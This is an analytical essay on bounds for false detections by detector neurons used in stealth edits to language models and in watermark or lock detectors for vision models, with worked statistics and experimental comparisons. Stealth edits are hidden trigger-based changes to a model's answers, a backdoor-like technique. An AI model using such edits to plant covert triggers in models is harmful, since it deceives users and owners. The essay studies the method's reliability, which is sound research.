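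However, 1 − *r* has to be small compared with θ, which is only 0.005. For a prompt with *r* = 0.99, an error of 1%, the neuron fires at cosines above about 0.985 instead of 0.995. This widens the permitted angle from 5.7 to 9.9 degrees and can cause false detections. For a prompt with *r* = 1.01, the required cosine is above 1, so the neuron cannot fire at all.

A limit on the error would restore the guarantee. If *r* never fell below 0.99, every prompt that fired the neuron would have a cosine of at least 0.985 with the trigger, and the theorem would hold with θ = 0.015 instead of 0.005. More pairs would count as close under this wider cap, so the intrinsic dimension and the strength of the bound would fall or, at best, stay the same.

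## Why should a detector usually do better than its bound?

The share of prompts that activate a detector neuron varies by trigger, but the theorem sets one upper limit for all triggers. Sutton and colleagues expect practical systems to stay well below this limit, and the geometry of the proof explains much of the expected gap.

Two steps in the proof loosen the bound. Two prompts that both fire the neuron must lie in the cap around this one trigger, but the proof counts close pairs anywhere on the sphere. At θ = 0.005, it also counts pairs up to 11.5 degrees apart, twice the cap's half-angle of 5.7 degrees. How much these steps loosen the bound depends on the distribution of the prompts.

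### Three distributions of prompts

Suppose the feature vectors are spread evenly over a sphere in three dimensions. A cap whose half-angle has cosine 1 − θ covers θ/2 of the surface, so with θ = 0.005 the neuron fires on 0.25% of prompts, wherever its trigger lies. The vectors within 11.5 degrees of a given prompt's vector fill a larger cap, which covers (1 − 0.98005)/2 of the surface, or just under 1%. The bound is the square root of that share, about 10%, which is 40 times the actual rate.

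The probability that two prompts both fire the neuron is 0.25% squared, or 1 in 160,000. But across the whole sphere, 1 pair in 400 are within 5.7 degrees of each other, and about 1 in 100 are within 11.5 degrees. Counting pairs across the whole sphere raises the probability 400-fold, and doubling the angle raises it another fourfold. Taking the square root reduces these factors to 20 and 2.

Both factors grow with the number of dimensions. On an evenly covered sphere in eight dimensions, the bound is 0.13%, but the actual error rate is about one in 69 million. That bound is close to the 0.22% estimated for the jet-pack in GPT-J. Real feature vectors are not evenly spread, so GPT-J's own rate could be very different, but a bound of this size is compatible with a tiny error rate.

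Now suppose that the prompts form 10,000 equally common clusters. Vectors in the same cluster are less than 5.7 degrees apart, and vectors in different clusters are more than 11.5 degrees apart. (An ordinary sphere has room for fewer than 400 such clusters, so this example needs more dimensions.) A neuron whose trigger belongs to one cluster fires only on that cluster, which is 0.01% of prompts. Two random prompts are close if they come from the same cluster, which also has a probability of 0.01%. The bound is the square root of that probability, 1%, which is 100 times the actual rate. Doubling the angle doesn't loosen the bound here, because no pair is between 5.7 and 11.5 degrees apart. The bound is too high only because it also counts pairs in the other 9,999 clusters.

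Finally, suppose that 1% of prompts are greetings that differ slightly in wording, and their vectors form one tight cluster. All other vectors are spread evenly over a sphere with thousands of dimensions, where two of them are almost never close. Nearly all close pairs are then pairs of greetings, so close pairs make up 1% squared, or 0.01%, of all pairs, and the bound is 1%. The neuron reaches this bound if the trigger is a greeting, because it then fires on 1% of prompts. With any other trigger, it almost never fires on another prompt, but the bound is still 1%.

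| Distribution of feature vectors | Trigger | Actual rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over an ordinary sphere | Anywhere | 0.25% | 10% |
| 10,000 equal tight clusters | In one cluster | 0.01% | 1% |
| One cluster with 1% of prompts, the rest spread out | In the cluster | 1% | 1% |

The 10,000 clusters and the single cluster of greetings have the same share of close pairs, so they have the same intrinsic dimension, 12.3. Any formula that uses only the intrinsic dimension must give both the same limit, and that limit can't be below 1%, or it would be wrong for the greetings. The theorem is therefore tight in the same sense as Cantelli's inequality, because for any value of the bound, a single cluster of the right size comes arbitrarily close to it.

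A better proof couldn't leave out the doubling of the angle either. Suppose 0.5% of prompts lie just inside one edge of the cap, another 0.5% lie just inside the opposite edge, and the rest are far from every other prompt. The neuron fires on 1% of prompts, but only 0.005% of pairs are within 5.7 degrees. The square root of that would give a limit of 0.71%, which is below the actual rate. Counting pairs up to 11.5 degrees apart gives the correct limit of 1%.

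### The average over triggers

The person who edits a model has no particular reason to pick the trigger that causes the most false detections. A simple way to represent a typical edit is to draw the trigger at random from the same distribution as the prompts. Let *y* be the feature vector of this trigger and *x* that of an independently drawn prompt. The neuron fires when ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ ≥ 1 − θ. Since ⟨*y*, *y*⟩ = 1, the firing rate averaged over all triggers is exactly

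P(⟨*x* − *y*, *y*⟩ ≥ −θ).

This is the share of pairs within 5.7 degrees. All these pairs are also within 11.5 degrees, and the share of pairs within 11.5 degrees is the square of the worst-case bound. Hence

average rate ≤ (worst-case bound)².

This result follows from the definitions and is not one of the paper's theorems. It holds only if the trigger and the prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution. It also includes cases in which both draws produce the same prompt. Those are correct detections, so the average rate of false detections can only be lower.

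All three examples satisfy the inequality. On the ordinary sphere, the average is 0.25% and the square of the bound is 1%. The average is 0.01% for both the 10,000 clusters and the single cluster. In the single cluster, 1% of triggers are greetings, and those greetings have a rate of 1%. In both clustered examples the average equals the square of the bound, so the inequality can't be improved in general.

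In the paper that introduced this intrinsic dimension, Sutton and colleagues used the same probability to bound how often a classifier that learns a class of data from *k* examples recognises a new member. If *p* is the probability that two random members of the class meet the condition above, the classifier recognises a new member with probability between *p*^*k* and 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one example, both limits equal *p*. The detector neuron is this classifier with the trigger as its only example, except that when the neuron recognises another member of the class, it counts as a false detection instead of a success.

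For the jet-pack in GPT-J, the estimated worst-case rate on Wikipedia text is 0.22%, so the average rate over triggers is at most the square of that, or about 1 in 200,000. If more than 2.2% of triggers had a rate of at least 0.022%, a tenth of the bound, the average would exceed 2.2% × 0.022%, which equals the square of 0.22%. So at least 97.8% of triggers have an actual rate below a tenth of the bound, and by the same argument, at most 0.22% can reach the bound.

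This is a good reason to expect a neuron to do better than its bound, but only if the bound is small. With a bound of 10%, the argument still allows every trigger to have a rate of 1%, a tenth of the bound, because the average would then be exactly 10% squared.

The trigger may also come from a different distribution than the prompts. The average rate is then the share of trigger-prompt pairs within 5.7 degrees, and it can be anywhere from zero to the worst-case bound. For example, the average is 1% if all triggers are greetings and 1% of prompts are greetings, and zero if no prompt resembles any trigger.

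Sutton and colleagues defined a relative intrinsic dimension for pairs of distributions, because the dimension of one distribution doesn't determine how well it can be told apart from another. They illustrated this with two classes of points, each spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. In high dimensions, a flat boundary separates the classes almost perfectly once the balls' centres are far enough apart. Below that distance, its accuracy drops sharply towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. If the balls don't overlap, one dimension is enough for perfect separation. Similarly, a high intrinsic dimension among a chatbot's prompts limits the damage any trigger can do, but the actual damage depends on where the trigger lies relative to those prompts.

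### Unused knowledge and cover for the worst trigger

A bound can be loose because it uses only part of what is known about the distribution. With the 10,000 clusters, even the worst trigger has a rate of 0.01%, since no cap can reach two clusters. The formula gives 1% only because it uses the share of close pairs and ignores how they are arranged. A user who knew that the clusters were equally common could use 0.01% as the limit, much as a user who knows that scores are normal can replace Cantelli's 10% with 0.135%.

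The theorem's argument can use some of this knowledge if we draw three prompts instead of two. If a neuron fires on a share *q* of prompts, all three fire it with probability *q*³, and any three that do are within 11.5 degrees of one another. So *q* is at most the cube root of the share of triples in which all three prompts are close. For the 10,000 clusters, that share is one in 100 million, and the bound falls from 1% to 0.22%. With four prompts it falls to 0.1%. For the single cluster of greetings, the bound stays at 1% however many prompts we draw, because a neuron triggered by greetings does fire on 1% of prompts. But close triples are much rarer than close pairs, so estimating their share takes more data.

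The greetings show that the limit is also loose because it has to cover the worst trigger. Even a user who knew the distribution of prompts perfectly could not lower it, since it would still have to hold for every trigger, including a greeting. It falls only if the user also knows something about the trigger, for instance that it is a question about somebody's native language and that few prompts resemble it.

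A detector's designer can reduce the risk of landing in a cluster through how they choose the neuron's direction. In their detectors for vision models, Sutton and colleagues draw the direction uniformly at random from the whole sphere, then search for an input that matches it. A stealth edit leaves less choice, because the neuron's direction has to be the feature vector of the prompt whose answer the editor wants to change.

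### Adding up error probabilities

Many guarantees cover more than one detector or input. They usually rely on the union bound, which limits the chance of at least one error to the sum of the separate error probabilities. This sum counts overlapping errors more than once, so it can exceed the true chance. Suppose 100 detectors each fire on 1% of clean prompts. The union bound on the share of clean prompts that set off at least one detector is then 100%. The true share is that high only if no prompt sets off two detectors. It is 63% if the detectors err independently and 1% if they all fire on the same prompts.

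For rare, independent errors, the union bound adds little slack of its own, but it sums the slack in every term. The neuron in the example with 10,000 clusters has an actual false-detection rate of 0.01% and a bound of 1%. On 100 independent prompts, its chance of at least one false detection is about 1%, but the 100 bounds sum to 100%, which is vacuous. A detector that hardly ever errs can therefore have a useful guarantee for one input and none for a hundred. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021), a guarantee became vacuous for more than 10 inputs, although the neuron did not activate on any validation input in any of the 20 runs.

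Detector neurons that share one layer allow a smaller limit than the sum. Let *b* be the bound for one neuron, and suppose the layer has *N* of them, all with the same θ. Assign each prompt that fires at least one neuron to the first neuron on the list that it fires. This divides these prompts into *N* groups with shares *p*₁, …, *p*_*N* of all prompts. Two prompts in the same group fire the same neuron, so they form a close pair. It follows that

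*p*₁² + … + *p*_*N*² ≤ *b*².

For a fixed sum of squares, the plain sum is largest when all the shares are equal. The probability that a prompt fires at least one of the *N* neurons is therefore at most √*N* × *b*, whereas the union bound gives *N* × *b*. The √*N* × *b* bound is the original theorem when there is one neuron, and it is 100 times smaller than the union bound when there are 10,000.

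The new limit is a worst case because it holds for every set of *N* triggers. If the triggers are drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts, the average rates add up to at most *N* × *b*². This bound again applies to the average over possible triggers, so a particular set could exceed it.

Sutton and colleagues estimated *b* for jet-packs with 10,000 edits in three models, using short factual statements as prompts. The other columns follow from their estimates:

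| Model | Bound for one neuron | Union bound for 10,000 | Smaller worst-case limit | Limit on the average over triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8b | 0.18% | 1,800% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-J | 0.27% | 2,700% | 27% | 7% |
| Mamba 1.4b | 0.48% | 4,800% | 48% | 23% |

The union bound is vacuous for all three models. The smaller worst-case limit rules out a detector firing on most prompts, with the same intrinsic dimension and no further assumptions about the triggers. The last column is valid only if the triggers and the test prompts come from the same distribution. This is approximately true in the experiment. Both came from the same collection of factual statements, but the researchers removed duplicate edits and kept only edits for which they could find a working correction.

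### When the rate comes close to the bound

A neuron's rate approaches the bound when much of the total closeness among prompts is concentrated around its trigger. This happens when the prompts have one dominant cluster and the trigger resembles the prompts in it. If the prompts form many small clusters of equal size, no trigger brings the rate near the bound.

Some practical settings make the bad case more likely. A company is most likely to correct its chatbot's answer to a question that many customers ask, and those customers will word it in similar ways. If the model represents these variants by nearly the same vector, the neuron fires on all of them. Under the strict definition for stealth edits, these are all false detections, although the corrected answer may well suit most of the variants. The same firing rate would do more harm if the shared vector reflected the format of the prompts,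 because prompts with different correct answers would then get the same answer.

The chosen layer also matters. Sutton and colleagues find a low intrinsic dimension in early layers. They take a prompt's feature vector at its last token, and many of their factual statements, like the one about Devedjian, stop just before the missing answer. Early layers may not yet have combined the last token with enough of the earlier words to separate statements with the same ending, which could explain the low dimension. A low dimension raises the bound and gives less reason to expect a detector to beat it by a wide margin. For example, if 25% of all pairs are close, the bound is 50% and the limit on the average over triggers is 25%.

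Even if ordinary prompts are well spread, related edits can be a problem for GRACE, the editing method that compares prompts with a stored list, because they can change its thresholds. Sutton and colleagues expect such changes to raise the false-positive rate significantly, and they cite a loss of specificity in GRACE's original results after 1,000 edits. Their own test prompts were mostly unrelated, and the thresholds never changed. A bound calculated for the original threshold would not apply to a wider one, so the actual rate could exceed that bound.

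## How did measured false detections in language models compare with the bound?

Sutton and colleagues compared measured false detections with their bound on three open language models (Llama 3 8b, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4b). The wrong answers they corrected came from two public collections. Multi-CounterFact (MCF) contains short factual statements for a model to complete, and ZsRE contains factual questions.

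### One edit at a time

They sampled 1,000 edits from each collection and made them one at a time, in layers at various depths of each model, always with θ = 0.005. They then ran each new detector neuron on all the other prompts in the same collection and on 20,000 texts from Wikipedia, each cut off at a random length between 2 and 100 tokens.

The measured false-positive rate is the share of these prompts that produced any positive signal, even one far below the 50 that the exact trigger produces. Sutton and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension for the bound from the same two sources, so each measured rate has a bound for the same kind of text.

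In early layers, the intrinsic dimension was low, so the bound was weak. In the middle and later layers of all three models, the bound was close to zero, and almost no other prompt in the collection activated a detector.

This experiment matches the theorem closely because it tests one neuron with a fixed trigger on many prompts. But the published curves show the mean over the edits, whereas the bound holds for the worst trigger. Suppose one edit in 1,000 fired on 10% of prompts and the other 999 never fired. The mean would be 0.01%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%. Neither number would be visible in the graphs that Sutton and colleagues showed at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, because the axis runs from 0 to 100%.

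Sutton and colleagues also checked whether edits changed the text that the models produce. They used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the words of a text. For each test prompt, they divided the edited model's perplexity on the original model's continuation by the original model's perplexity on it. A ratio of 1 means no change. After a single edit, the average ratio was 1.0007 in Llama and 1.0008 in GPT-J. The ratios were 1.036 and 1.068 for ROME, an older editing method that has no detector and slightly changes the model's response to every input.

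False detections do not account for all of these small changes. A single edit overwrites an existing neuron, and losing that neuron can change the output even if the detector never fires. To separate the two effects, Sutton and colleagues set the same neuron to zero without adding an edit. This alone produced most of the change in later layers, but in Mamba's early layers the edit itself seemed to be responsible.

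### The threshold test

On MCF and ZsRE prompts, θ = 0.05 gave a bound of roughly 10% or more in most layers of most models, so Sutton and colleagues chose θ = 0.005. At θ = 0.05, a bound of 10% means that 1% of all pairs of prompts are within 36 degrees of each other.

The comparison covers only the bounds, so nobody knows from this work how many false detections the wider neuron would have made.

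### Ten thousand edits at once

In the largest test, Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 MCF edits into a single jet-pack, in one layer a little past the middle of each model. They tested it on the remaining 10,877 MCF prompts and on 19,500 Wikipedia texts, after using another 500 Wikipedia texts to calculate the average feature vector.

| Model and layer | Measured rate, other MCF prompts | Bound, MCF | Measured rate, Wikipedia | Bound, Wikipedia |
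|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8b, layer 17 | 0.08% | 0.18% | 0 | 0.07% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 0.02% | 0.27% | 0 | 0.22% |
| Mamba 1.4b, layer 33 | 0.06% | 0.48% | 0 | 0.05% |

On MCF prompts, the bounds are between 2 and 14 times the measured rates. This fairly small gap doesn't show that the bounds are tight, because each bound is for one neuron, while a prompt counts as a false detection in the measured rate if it fires any of the jet-pack's 10,000 neurons.

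The appendix that sets out this rule also mentions a false-positive rate per edit, but the table appears to contain the pooled rate. If it contained the rate per edit, Llama's neurons would fire on 0.08% of prompts on average. When triggers and prompts come from the same distribution, the average over triggers cannot exceed the square of the bound. The square of 0.18% is about 0.0003%, so the measured rate would be some 250 times too high. A pooled rate would not conflict with this limit, and the paper also describes the corresponding graphs for smaller jet-packs as pooled.

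Pooling makes the comparison stricter than the theorem requires. No neuron can fire on more prompts than the whole jet-pack does, so even the worst of Llama's 10,000 neurons had a measured rate of at most 0.08%, well under its bound of 0.18%. The means from the single-edit experiment could not establish that the worst neuron was under its bound.

The typical neuron's false detection rate was much lower still. A rate of 0.08% among 10,877 prompts is about nine prompts. If each fired just one neuron, the average rate per neuron was about one in 12 million, and the bound is more than 20,000 times that. The average would be higher if some prompts fired many neurons at once, but the pooled rate doesn't measure how many neurons each prompt fired.

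The limit that grows with the square root of the number of neurons covers all 10,000 neurons, so it is a fair comparison for the pooled rate. This limit is 18% to 48%, depending on the model, which is about 200 to 1,400 times the measured rates.

The bounds also do not predict which model has the most false detections. Llama has the lowest bound on MCF prompts but the highest measured rate. The order of the measured rates is uncertain, though, because they correspond to only about nine prompts for Llama, two for GPT-J and six or seven for Mamba.

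A bound for Wikipedia texts doesn't apply to MCF prompts, so measured rates on MCF prompts can exceed it without contradicting the theorem. Llama's measured rate on MCF prompts is 0.08%, above its Wikipedia bound of 0.07%, and Mamba's is 0.06%, above its Wikipedia bound of 0.05%. The measured rates also combine results from 10,000 neurons, which is another reason they don't contradict the theorem.

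One edit's detector can also fire falsely on another edit's trigger. In Llama, 17 of the 10,000 edits that had worked alone no longer gave the right answer once all of them were in place. In GPT-J and Mamba, the success rate stayed at 100%. With smaller jet-packs of 1,000 or 4,000 edits, this interference was rare except in Mamba's early layers.

### Longer and more varied text

MCF prompts are short and Wikipedia is fairly uniform, so Sutton and colleagues also built detectors for 1,000 MCF edits and tested them on Pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents from a large, varied text collection. Memory and length limits excluded some documents for two of the models.

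| Model and layer | Documents tested | Mean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8b, layer 21 | 9,710 | 0 |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 8,640 | 0 |
| Mamba 1.4b, layer 33 | 10,000 | 0.0155% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with those for the 10,000 edits, because there are a tenth as many detectors, Llama's are in layer 21 instead of layer 17, and the paper gives no bound for Pile-10k text. The rates also appear to be averages over separate detectors, since each has a standard deviation, which a single pooled rate would not have.

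This last difference matters for Mamba. Its mean of 0.0155% on Pile-10k is about 1.5 documents per detector, or some 1,550 false detections across all 1,000 detectors. If every one came from a different document, 15.5% of the documents would have set off at least one detector. If the same few documents set off most of the detectors, that share could be as low as 0.03%. Mamba's result on Pile-10k may therefore be better or much worse than its 0.06% on MCF.

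The theorem and the tests on MCF use the feature vector at the end of a prompt, but a neuron in a language model processes every token. It therefore has 1,000 chances to fire in a 1,000-token document, and a false detection partway through can affect the text that follows.

Sutton and colleagues also measured perplexity on all of Pile-10k for GPT-J and for three copies with one edit each. All four had the same perplexity per word, 18.5724. Frequent false detections anywhere in the documents would probably have changed that number, though a few could go unnoticed in an average over so much text. On a small set of science questions, accuracy fell from 48.90% to 48.44% in all three edited copies. It fell by the same amount when the researchers only set the overwritten neuron to zero, so false detections are an unlikely cause.

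### How far the evidence goes

The "guaranteed" rates in the table are estimates, given without a margin of error, and they can depend on very few texts. Mamba's Wikipedia bound of 0.05% corresponds to about 50 close pairs among the 190 million that 19,500 texts can form. A group of ten nearly identical texts could account for 45 of those pairs. If the sample had contained 15 such texts instead of ten, the bound would have been about 0.08%.

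This uncertainty is too small to overturn the results on MCF. The measured rates were already below the estimated bounds, and because the bound grows with the square root of the share of close pairs, doubling that share would raise it by only 41%. A change in the kind of text could matter much more, since Mamba's two bounds differ by a factor of ten.

Finding no false detections on Wikipedia text does not prove that the true rate is zero. If a jet-pack's true rate were 0.01%, a test on 19,500 independent texts would still find none about one time in seven.

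The comparison with GRACE is another reason not to treat the bound as a forecast. In GPT-J, the bound for GRACE is 2.6 times the bound for the jet-pack, but Sutton and colleagues found similar false-positive rates for the two. Centring the feature vectors clearly improved the bound, but any improvement in the actual rate was too small for their tests to show.

Sutton and colleagues were testing their own method, and they chose the threshold, layers and prompt collections. The work passed peer review for the main track of NeurIPS 2024, but reviewers rarely rerun experiments. The code page, *Stealth edits for provably fixing or attacking large language models*, provides scripts for reproducing the results, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

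The models are also old by 2026 standards. GPT-J dates from 2021, Mamba from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. The theorem applies to newer models too, but calculating its bound for them would require estimating their intrinsic dimension.

The same group's 2025 work on detector neurons used vision models instead. One bound that Sutton and colleagues prove there assumes that the detector's direction and the input are both random. It is strongest when the feature space has many dimensions but the feature vectors vary mainly along a few of them, because a random direction is then unlikely to line up with any input. This advantage doesn't extend to stealth edits, because their directions aren't random.

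The nearest independent evidence on language models comes from *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026), which compared several editing methods on newer models. It tested GRACE with up to 10,000 ZsRE edits on four models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. GRACE scored 1.00 throughout for leaving answers to unrelated questions unchanged, but only 0.01 to 0.03 on rephrased versions of the edited questions. Its detectors were evidently very narrow in these models too.

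However, these scores measure correct words in the output, not detections, and they are too coarse to test bounds like those above. A score can still round to 1.00 when almost 0.5% of the answers have changed, which is more than any bound in the table for 10,000 edits.

Fang and colleagues' method, HoReN, uses much wider detectors so that it can recognise rephrased questions. For Llama models, it first moves the prompt's vector slightly towards the stored ones, then fires at a cosine of about 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.995 for a stealth edit. With up to 10,000 ZsRE edits on the same four models, it still scored at least 0.97 on unrelated questions.

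The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.68 on WikiBigEdit, a collection whose test questions share subjects and related facts with the edits. Fang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the more complex wording of its prompts, so wide detectors may not be the only cause. Still, the low rates in the 10,000-edit test may not carry over to a company's chatbot, because the MCF prompts were mostly unrelated to one another, while a company that corrects one answer about a product will receive many other questions about that product.

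## Can a bound be computed from test data alone?

The pair-based bound covers every possible trigger, but someone who has already built a detector needs a bound only for that detector. They can run it on clean inputs and count the false detections. If it flags none of 2,000 independent clean inputs, a standard formula gives an upper bound of 0.15% on its false-positive rate, with 95% confidence.

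In their 2025 paper on vision models, Sutton and colleagues prove one bound that uses only such counts and another that uses the variance of the feature vectors. Their detector neurons protect a model's owner. A "stained" model responds unusually to a secret image, which lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. An ordinary image that sets off the detector weakens this evidence. A "locked" model works properly only when the image contains a secret patch, but an ordinary image that sets off the detector can unlock the model for that image.

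The neuron has a direction *w* of length 1 and fires on an image *x* when its response ⟨*w*, φ(*x*)⟩ exceeds a threshold Δ. Here the feature vectors φ(*x*) keep their original lengths, so responses can be larger than 1.

### A bound for a detector drawn at random

Theorem 1 of this paper (which numbers its theorems separately from the stealth-edit paper) assumes that the owner draws *w* uniformly from the sphere of all directions. Let *d* be the number of coordinates, μ the average feature vector and *V* the total variance, which is the average squared distance of a feature vector from μ. If Δ is greater than the length of μ, then approximately

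P(the detector fires) ≤ *V* / (*d*(Δ − ‖μ‖)²).

The proof has three steps.

1. For any fixed *w*, Chebyshev's inequality limits how often the response strays far from its average, using the variance of the response.
2. Averaged over all directions, that variance is *V*/*d*. The squares of the *d* components of *w* add up to 1, so each is 1/*d* on average.
3. The average response, ⟨*w*, μ⟩, is at most ‖μ‖, so the threshold is at least Δ − ‖μ‖ above it.

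The printed theorem has a more complicated expression in place of 1/*d*. That expression is slightly too small, apparently because an integral has the wrong exponent, but the error is only 0.3% for 576 coordinates.

A large *d* lowers the bound only if *V* doesn't grow with it. If each of 1,000 coordinates has variance 1, then *V* = 1,000, and *V* and *d* cancel. If only ten of them vary, then *V* = 10, and the bound is 100 times smaller at the same distance between Δ and ‖μ‖. Sutton and colleagues report that feature vectors typically vary mainly along a few directions.

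If *d* = 576, the average feature vector is zero, and the threshold is a quarter of √*V*, the bound is 16/576, or 2.8%. This is looser than necessary because it counts very low responses as well as very high ones, and only the high ones fire the neuron. The directions *w* and −*w* are equally likely, so the two are equally common, and counting only the high responses halves the bound to 1.4%. The highest firing rate that any distribution with this variance can produce is about 0.5%, which occurs when roughly 4% of images have feature vectors of length 5√*V* and the rest have length zero. If all the vectors have length √*V*, the rate is below one in 65 million. This figure comes from an inequality that Sutton and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper to show that two customers are unlikely to receive similar detectors.

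Later training can shift the responses. A corollary in the paper accounts for this by replacing Δ with Δ − δ, where δ is the largest change in any response. In the example, a shift of up to half the threshold would quadruple the bound to 11%.

### A bound for a detector that already exists

Theorem 2 fixes the detector and the threshold. Suppose that *m* test images, drawn independently from the same distribution as future images, produce *n* false detections. The theorem limits the false-positive rate to

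1 − sup over ε > 0 of ((*m* − *n*)/*m* − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2*m*ε²)).

The supremum means that the user picks the margin ε that gives the lowest bound. For *m* = 2,000 and *n* = 0, that margin is ε = 0.040, which makes the first factor 0.960 and the second 0.997. The bound is then 1 − 0.960 × 0.997, or about 4.3%. This is the lowest bound possible for any detector tested on 2,000 images, however rarely it fires.

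The bounds from the two theorems are not comparable because they limit different probabilities. Suppose one in 100 possible detectors fires on every image and the other 99 never fire. Theorem 1 averages over the draw of both the detector and the image, so the probability it limits is 1%. Theorem 2 limits the rate of the detector the owner actually drew, which is either 0% or 100%. An owner who has not yet drawn a detector can use Theorem 1 to judge whether a layer is suitable. After the draw, the rate of that detector matters more.

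### Where the confidence level went

No bound computed from a random sample can be certain, but Sutton and colleagues describe the result of Theorem 2 as a guaranteed upper bound, and the formula contains no confidence level. For example, a detector that fires on 10% of images has a tiny chance of firing on none of the 2,000 test images, and the formula would then give a bound of 4.3%.

The proof in the paper's appendix relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the gap between the measured and true shares of responses at or below a threshold. The gap is at most ε at every threshold at once, except with probability at most 2e^(−2*m*ε²) over the draw of the *m* test images. The false-positive rate, by contrast, is a probability over one new image.

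The proof then multiplies the limit for a typical test set by the probability of getting such a set. The resulting inequality can still fail for an unlucky test set, even though it appears to concern only a new image. A user who fixes ε at 0.040 before testing can instead correctly state, with at least 99.7% confidence, that the false-positive rate is at most *n*/*m* plus 4.0 percentage points. Multiplying by the confidence level raises the bound to 4.3%, and the user still needs to state the confidence level.

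### The exact limit and the rule of three

If a detector's true false-positive rate is *q*, the chance that it stays silent on *m* independent clean inputs is (1 − *q*)^*m*. The exact 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)^*m* = 0.05 gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*),

which is 0.15% for *m* = 2,000. This is about 29 times lower than the bound from Theorem 2. The difference in confidence explains only a factor of two, since the exact limit at 99.7% confidence is 0.29%. If the true rate were 4.3%, the chance of no false detections in 2,000 images would be less than one in 10³⁸.

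Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small, so *mq* ≈ 3 and the limit is about 3/*m*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three", for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

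The exact limit shrinks like 1/*m* because a detector with rate *q* fires *mq* times on average, and zero firings become implausible once that average exceeds 3. The DKW inequality uses one margin for all thresholds, so the margin must be wide enough for the noisier ones, such as a threshold that half of all responses exceed, where the error shrinks like 1/√*m*. On 2,000 images, a measured share near one half has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.07 points at a true rate of 0.1%.

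The gap narrows when false detections are common. With 200 among 2,000 images, Theorem 2 gives 14.3% and the exact binomial limit is 11.2%.

The DKW inequality has a wide margin, but with it a user can choose the threshold after seeing the test responses. A user can also do this with the exact limit when there are no false detections. The chance that more than a share *q* of future responses exceed the highest of *m* test responses is at most (1 − *q*)^*m*, so the limit holds for any threshold at or above that highest response.

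### How many clean tests are enough?

A user can apply the same formula to plan how many tests to run. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies it to a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

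Detectors usually need much lower rates. The binomial figures below appear in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and the last column follows from Theorem 2. Both sets of figures assume the test produces no false detections.

| Bound wanted | Tests for the exact 95% limit | Tests for Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 320 |
| 1% | 299 | About 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 5.9 million |

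A smaller test can easily miss a rare error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure. For the scanner that flagged none of 13 clean models, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is 20.6%.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses this limit for a detector of AI-written text, explains that the 95% confidence refers to repeated independent audits of a fixed size. It is not the probability that this particular detector's rate is below the limit. The size also has to be fixed in advance, because somebody who keeps testing batches of 299 inputs until one is clean will eventually get one, even if the true rate is well above 1%.

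Counting the texts that set off an edit can give a smaller limit than geometry. The 19,500 Wikipedia texts set off none of the 10,000 language-model edits. If the texts are independent, the exact limit is 0.015% for all the neurons in one model together. That is below every pair-based estimate for a single neuron on the same text, but it covers only those particular edits.

### What happened in the vision experiments

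Sutton and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two models that locate objects in pictures, SSDLite and Faster-RCNN. They drew 50 random detectors per layer for the classifiers and 40 per layer for the other models. Using the standard validation images from two public collections, ImageNet and COCO, they computed both bounds from 2,000 images and measured the detectors' actual responses on the rest.

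No ordinary image produced a stronger response than the trigger in any experiment. Of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, 48,000 were available for the measurement. If these images are independent and none of them sets off the detector, its false-positive rate is at most 0.006% with 95% confidence. For COCO, only 3,000 of the 5,000 images were available, so the limit rises to 0.1%.

These limits apply to one detector at a time. What we can conclude about the next randomly drawn detector depends on how many were tested in its layer. If 50 were tested and none produced a false detection, up to 5.8% of all possible detectors in that layer could still produce one on the same images, at 95% confidence. With 40 detectors, the figure is 7.2%.

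The count also uses a lenient definition, under which an image is a false detection only if its response exceeds the trigger's. A working detector needs a somewhat lower threshold so that the trigger passes with some margin, and some ordinary images might exceed that threshold. The language-model experiments used a stricter definition, under which any positive signal counted.

The paper plots the measured share of responses above each threshold beside both bounds and reports "excellent agreement between theory and practice", particularly for Theorem 2. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Theorem 2's bound is the measured share in one sample plus a margin, and the experiment compares it with the measured share in another sample from the same collection. The two should be close whenever the margin is small. At the trigger's own response, the measured share is zero, so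 the bound is the lowest value that the sample size allows. Theorem 1 could more easily fail this test, because it predicts the rate from variance and dimension without counting any detections. But its mean and variance are estimates, so the plotted curve is an estimated bound.

### One image or hundreds of samples?

All four models tested are mostly convolutional, so the detector slides a small window across a grid of features from each image and computes a response at each position. Sutton and colleagues used 50 positions from each of the 2,000 images for Theorem 1, and all positions whose windows do not overlap for Theorem 2.

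This makes *m* much larger than 2,000. For example, a grid of 56 × 56 features holds 324 non-overlapping 3 × 3 windows. With no false detections, 2,000 images would give *m* = 648,000, and the bound from Theorem 2 would fall from 4.3% to 0.29%.

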